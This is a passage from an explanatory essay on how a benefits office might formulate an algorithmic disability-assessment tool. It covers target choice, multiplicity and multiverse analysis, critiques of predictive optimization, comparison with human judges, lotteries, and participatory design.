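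If the law defines disability by a list of medical criteria, a defender of the technical view could rightly say that the office has no choice to make, since engineers shouldn't replace a legislature's definition with their own. But if the legal standard is whether someone can hold a job, evidence about stairs and transport is relevant too, and an assessor using the medical version would never see it.

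The available data can also rule out a version. If a city records dropped kerbs only near the homes of people who already receive benefits, the social version would lack this information for new applicants. The office would have to collect it before building the tool.

### Counting the people whose results change

Going through cases by hand shows how results can differ, but not how often. For that, the team needs rough working versions.

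Suppose the office can offer 100 of 1,000 applicants a fast-track review, and two equally accurate targets each produce a list of 100 people. If 60 people are on both lists, 40 are only on the first and 40 only on the second, so the choice of target decides the outcome for 80 people. They are 8% of the applicants, but switching targets gives 40% of the places to different people. In general, if two lists of k people share s names, the choice between them decides the outcome for 2(k − s) people.

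Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, extend this kind of count to every weighted mixture of several targets. Each person's score is

α₁ŷ₁ + … + α_Kŷ_K

where ŷ₁ is the prediction for the first target, ŷ₂ for the second and so on, all on a common scale. The weights α cannot be negative and add up to 1. For each person, an optimisation program finds the best and worst rank that any choice of weights could produce. If the best rank earns a place and the worst does not, that person's result depends on the weights.

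Comparing the targets one at a time can miss applicants who win only when the targets are combined. Suppose three applicants compete for one place and score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6) on two targets. The third applicant loses under either target alone, but wins under a weighted average that gives the first target a weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues tried the method on a partly synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, again using total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as targets. They call the share of people whose result can change "ambiguity". It was at most slightly above 2% when they kept one target and switched among models that predicted it almost equally well, and nearly 5% when they varied the weights on all three targets. The two figures are only roughly comparable because, under the paper's formulas, the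 first is a share of the selected patients and the second is a share of all patients.

The method also identifies patients whose results don't change with the weights. When the researchers selected the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected kept their places whatever the weights. This is a good reason to be confident about selecting them, but a weaker one for leaving out the patients who never get a place, because all three targets depend on contact with the health system. Someone who never sees a doctor would rank low on all three.

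Real systems already contain such weights. According to Watson-Daniels and colleagues, a tool that prioritises homeless people for housing in Allegheny County adds up three predictions: inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits. A simple sum gives the three equal weight, so a jail booking counts as much as inpatient mental health care.

### Testing many design decisions at once

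Choices other than the target can also change results. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) kept the target fixed and varied nine other decisions, such as whether to use race as an input, how to group people's ages and what cut-off to apply. Combining these decisions gave 61,440 versions of a system that predicts whether low-income Americans have public health insurance. This method, multiverse analysis, comes from psychology, where researchers use it to check whether a finding holds under other reasonable analyses of the data.

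They measured fairness by the largest gap between any two racial groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate, so 0 is the best score and 1 the worst. The 61,440 versions covered the entire range. Fairness was only weakly correlated with performance (0.149 with the F1 score), so a team could often have chosen a fairer version without losing much performance. The most influential decision was how to divide the data into training and test sets, which few people would think of as an ethical choice but which accounted for 37.5% of the variation in fairness.

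Simson and colleagues then evaluated each model in 28 ways without changing the model itself. For example, they compared either all racial groups with one another or white people with everyone else, and tested on either everyone or only people in Los Angeles. For 94.51% of the models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9 depending on the evaluation. A company could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair just by choosing how to evaluate it, which Simson and colleagues call "fairness hacking".

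These ranges probably exaggerate how differently the versions treat most people. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data. If only one member of a group in the test data has insurance, the model identifies either 100% or 0% of that group's insured members, so a single prediction can change the fairness score substantially. Some of the options, such as leaving small groups out of the training data, were also bad practice, as Simson and colleagues acknowledge.

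The benefits office can use the method without training thousands of models. When Simson and colleagues analysed random samples of 1% of their results, about 614 models each, they got almost the same estimates for the most important decisions, though not for the minor ones. The office should also choose its groups, test data and fairness measure before it sees any results, so that nobody can pick the most flattering evaluation afterwards.

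Later research has given developers few general rules. *Data as a Lever* (2025) notes that researchers still know little about how data processing affects disagreement among equally good models. It also warns that neither more nor less disagreement is always better.

### Whether to predict at all

The counts above assume that the office should build something. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that for one large class of systems, the starting assumption should be that they should not be built. The paper defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and making decisions about them based on those predictions. Courts do this when they use COMPAS to decide whom to detain before trial.

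They list seven problems with such systems. Two are poor proxies and the effects of decisions on outcomes, which came up earlier in connection with recorded targets. The other five are:

- The training data often come from a different place, time or population. A tool built on a small sample of defendants in Ohio is in use across the US.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Performance differs between groups for reasons that no change to the algorithm can remove.
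- A proper appeals process costs so much that it cancels out the savings from automation.
- People change their behaviour in response. One proposed score for allocating kidneys favoured patients who would live longest after a transplant. This would have given patients a reason not to look after their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed at a younger age were more likely to get a transplant.

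Wang and colleagues looked for all seven problems in eight consequential systems, including tools for hiring, lending and child welfare, and found at least partial evidence of every problem in every system. They conclude that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to show that a system avoids these problems before anyone uses it. Their standard is modest because it requires only the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers already claim for these systems.

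Wang and colleagues rate the evidence as partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations of system and problem, and they attribute this to companies' secrecy and a shortage of research. Evidence that a system has a problem also doesn't show that the problem is serious or that the alternative is better. Wang and colleagues accept that the burden of proof should depend on the stakes, on how much choice people have, and on whether a system distributes opportunities or burdens. An agency that predicts who might want a holiday and sends them advertisements has much less to justify than a court.

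Their argument might not apply to the benefits office, because a tool that matches Grace's present condition to official criteria doesn't predict her future. If the office instead trained the tool to predict which applicants would be out of work in a year, the tool would fit the definition of predictive optimization. The office would then have to answer different objections, even though only the training signal had changed.

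### Human decisions as the comparison

The main reply to Wang and colleagues is that an algorithm should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues developed this reply in research on bail. A judge who decides whether to detain a defendant before trial is already predicting what the defendant will do if released, so rejecting the algorithm means relying on the judge's prediction. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly, biased and often arbitrary.

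The comparison is fair but hard to carry out. Suppose judges and an algorithm would each release 700 of 1,000 defendants, but the algorithm would detain 100 people whom the judges released, 50 of whom missed court, and release 100 whom the judges detained. The algorithm would do better than the judges only if fewer than 50 of the people it newly released missed court. Researchers can't tell from the records how many would have, because those people were in jail. They can learn something by comparing strict and lenient judges who receive similar cases, because lenient judges release some people whom strict ones would detain.

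The direct comparisons that Wang and colleagues cite give algorithms little support. In one, people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did, and a simple model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS with 137. This suggests that the complex software is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that judges predict as well as COMPAS or the simple model. Another study found larger racial disparities in the recommendations of Allegheny County's child-welfare tool than in those made before the county introduced it.

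Wang and colleagues also criticise an example from a different paper by Kleinberg and colleagues, which proposes using predictions of death to decide who gets a new hip or knee. Reallocating the operations of the 10% of patients at highest risk would avoid 10,512 operations on people who die within a year, but would postpone surgery for 38,533 who survive the year. Wang and colleagues count this as almost four mistakes for every success, which is too harsh because about 49,000 other patients would get the operations instead. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much each group would benefit, which a prediction of death does not measure.

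There are also options besides judges and algorithms. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which reminding defendants of their court dates reduced the number who failed to appear. Comparing how well judges and algorithms predict missed court dates would not lead anyone to that solution.

Simple rules are another option. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, US authorities prioritized people by broad categories, such as age groups and healthcare workers, rather than ranking everyone by predicted risk of death. People could see when their turn would come and argue about whether the order was right. The categories also let authorities consider reasons other than risk, such as rewarding healthcare workers for the danger they had faced.

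A lottery can make sense when more people qualify than there are places. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) studies how many allocations are equally good in such cases, if the aim is to select as many qualified people as possible. If 300 applicants qualify and the office can review 200, every group of 200 qualified applicants is equally good by this standard, and there are more than 10⁸¹ such groups. A detailed ranking would make one of them look like the only correct choice.

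Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard, but not for decisions such as bail, where equal treatment matters more. A lottery should not decide which qualified applicants receive the benefit either, though it could fairly decide whose file staff read first.

### Who chooses, and when to reopen the choice

Legislators and officials who answer to the public should decide what counts as a disability for the benefit and how to weigh one need against another. Engineers should explain which formulations the data can support, and applicants and assessors should check whether the outputs make sense for real cases. Wang and colleagues argue that, in practice, governments that buy decision-making software often hand policy decisions to the developer without realising it.

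The office should write down which definitions it rejected and why, who made the choice, what the tool cannot report and how many people's results depended on the choice. Someone like Ines could then see that the office had considered the social model and chosen the medical one, and could object to that decision as well as to her own result.

The office should automatically reconsider its choice of formulation when the law changes or new users adopt the tool. Newman-Griffis and colleagues give the example of social workers starting to use software designed for physical therapists. The office should also reconsider if many files fit none of the categories, if appeals keep succeeding for the same reason, or if doctors start writing their notes to suit the software.

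### Whether participation and checklists change formulations

There is some evidence that involving the people affected changes a training signal. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which people who stutter disagreed with the labels on more than 25% of the clips in a widely cited dataset of stuttered speech. Annotators who don't stutter often followed rigid rules or went by what they could hear. People who stutter also used cues such as breathing and recognised the physical sensations that surround a stutter.

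The researchers then wrote new annotation guidelines with people who stutter, which changed the labels. Participation also changed the data. On the advice of team members and collaborators who stutter, the researchers recorded unscripted conversations and voice commands, whereas most such datasets come from laboratory tasks such as reading aloud.

Tang and colleagues report on their own projects, and they had no comparison team that worked without people who stutter. The disagreement also doesn't show whose labels are better for every purpose. A speaker is the best judge of whether she was stuttering, but a developer can test which labels help a voice assistant understand her.

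Participation can also leave a design unchanged. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, write that procedures for consulting stakeholders in architecture and urban design often legitimise unjust plans. Newman-Griffis and colleagues cite the paper in making a related complaint, that AI developers tend to ask marginalised communities for outside feedback instead of designing with them from the start. They want developers to pay disabled people for this work, and warn against treating any one disabled person's experience as universal.

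*Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input* (Simson, Draxler and colleagues, 2025) collects the public's views on how to design a machine learning system and shows how a team could use them to narrow down the combinations in a multiverse analysis. The public can then rule options out, but only if the developer agrees to follow their answers.

There is less evidence for checklists and frameworks. Wang and colleagues offer 27 questions for developers to answer before deploying a predictive system, and Newman-Griffis and colleagues intend their four elements to guide design teams. Neither paper tests whether teams that use these aids formulate problems differently. Guo and colleagues did test an aid in their experiment, and found that students chose more relevant targets when the software ranked targets by relevance and showed the scores.

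The benefits office could run a small test of its own. It could ask several teams to write a formulation for the same goal, and give half of them the six steps and a meeting with applicants. Assessors who don't know which teams had this help could then judge the results on files like Grace's.
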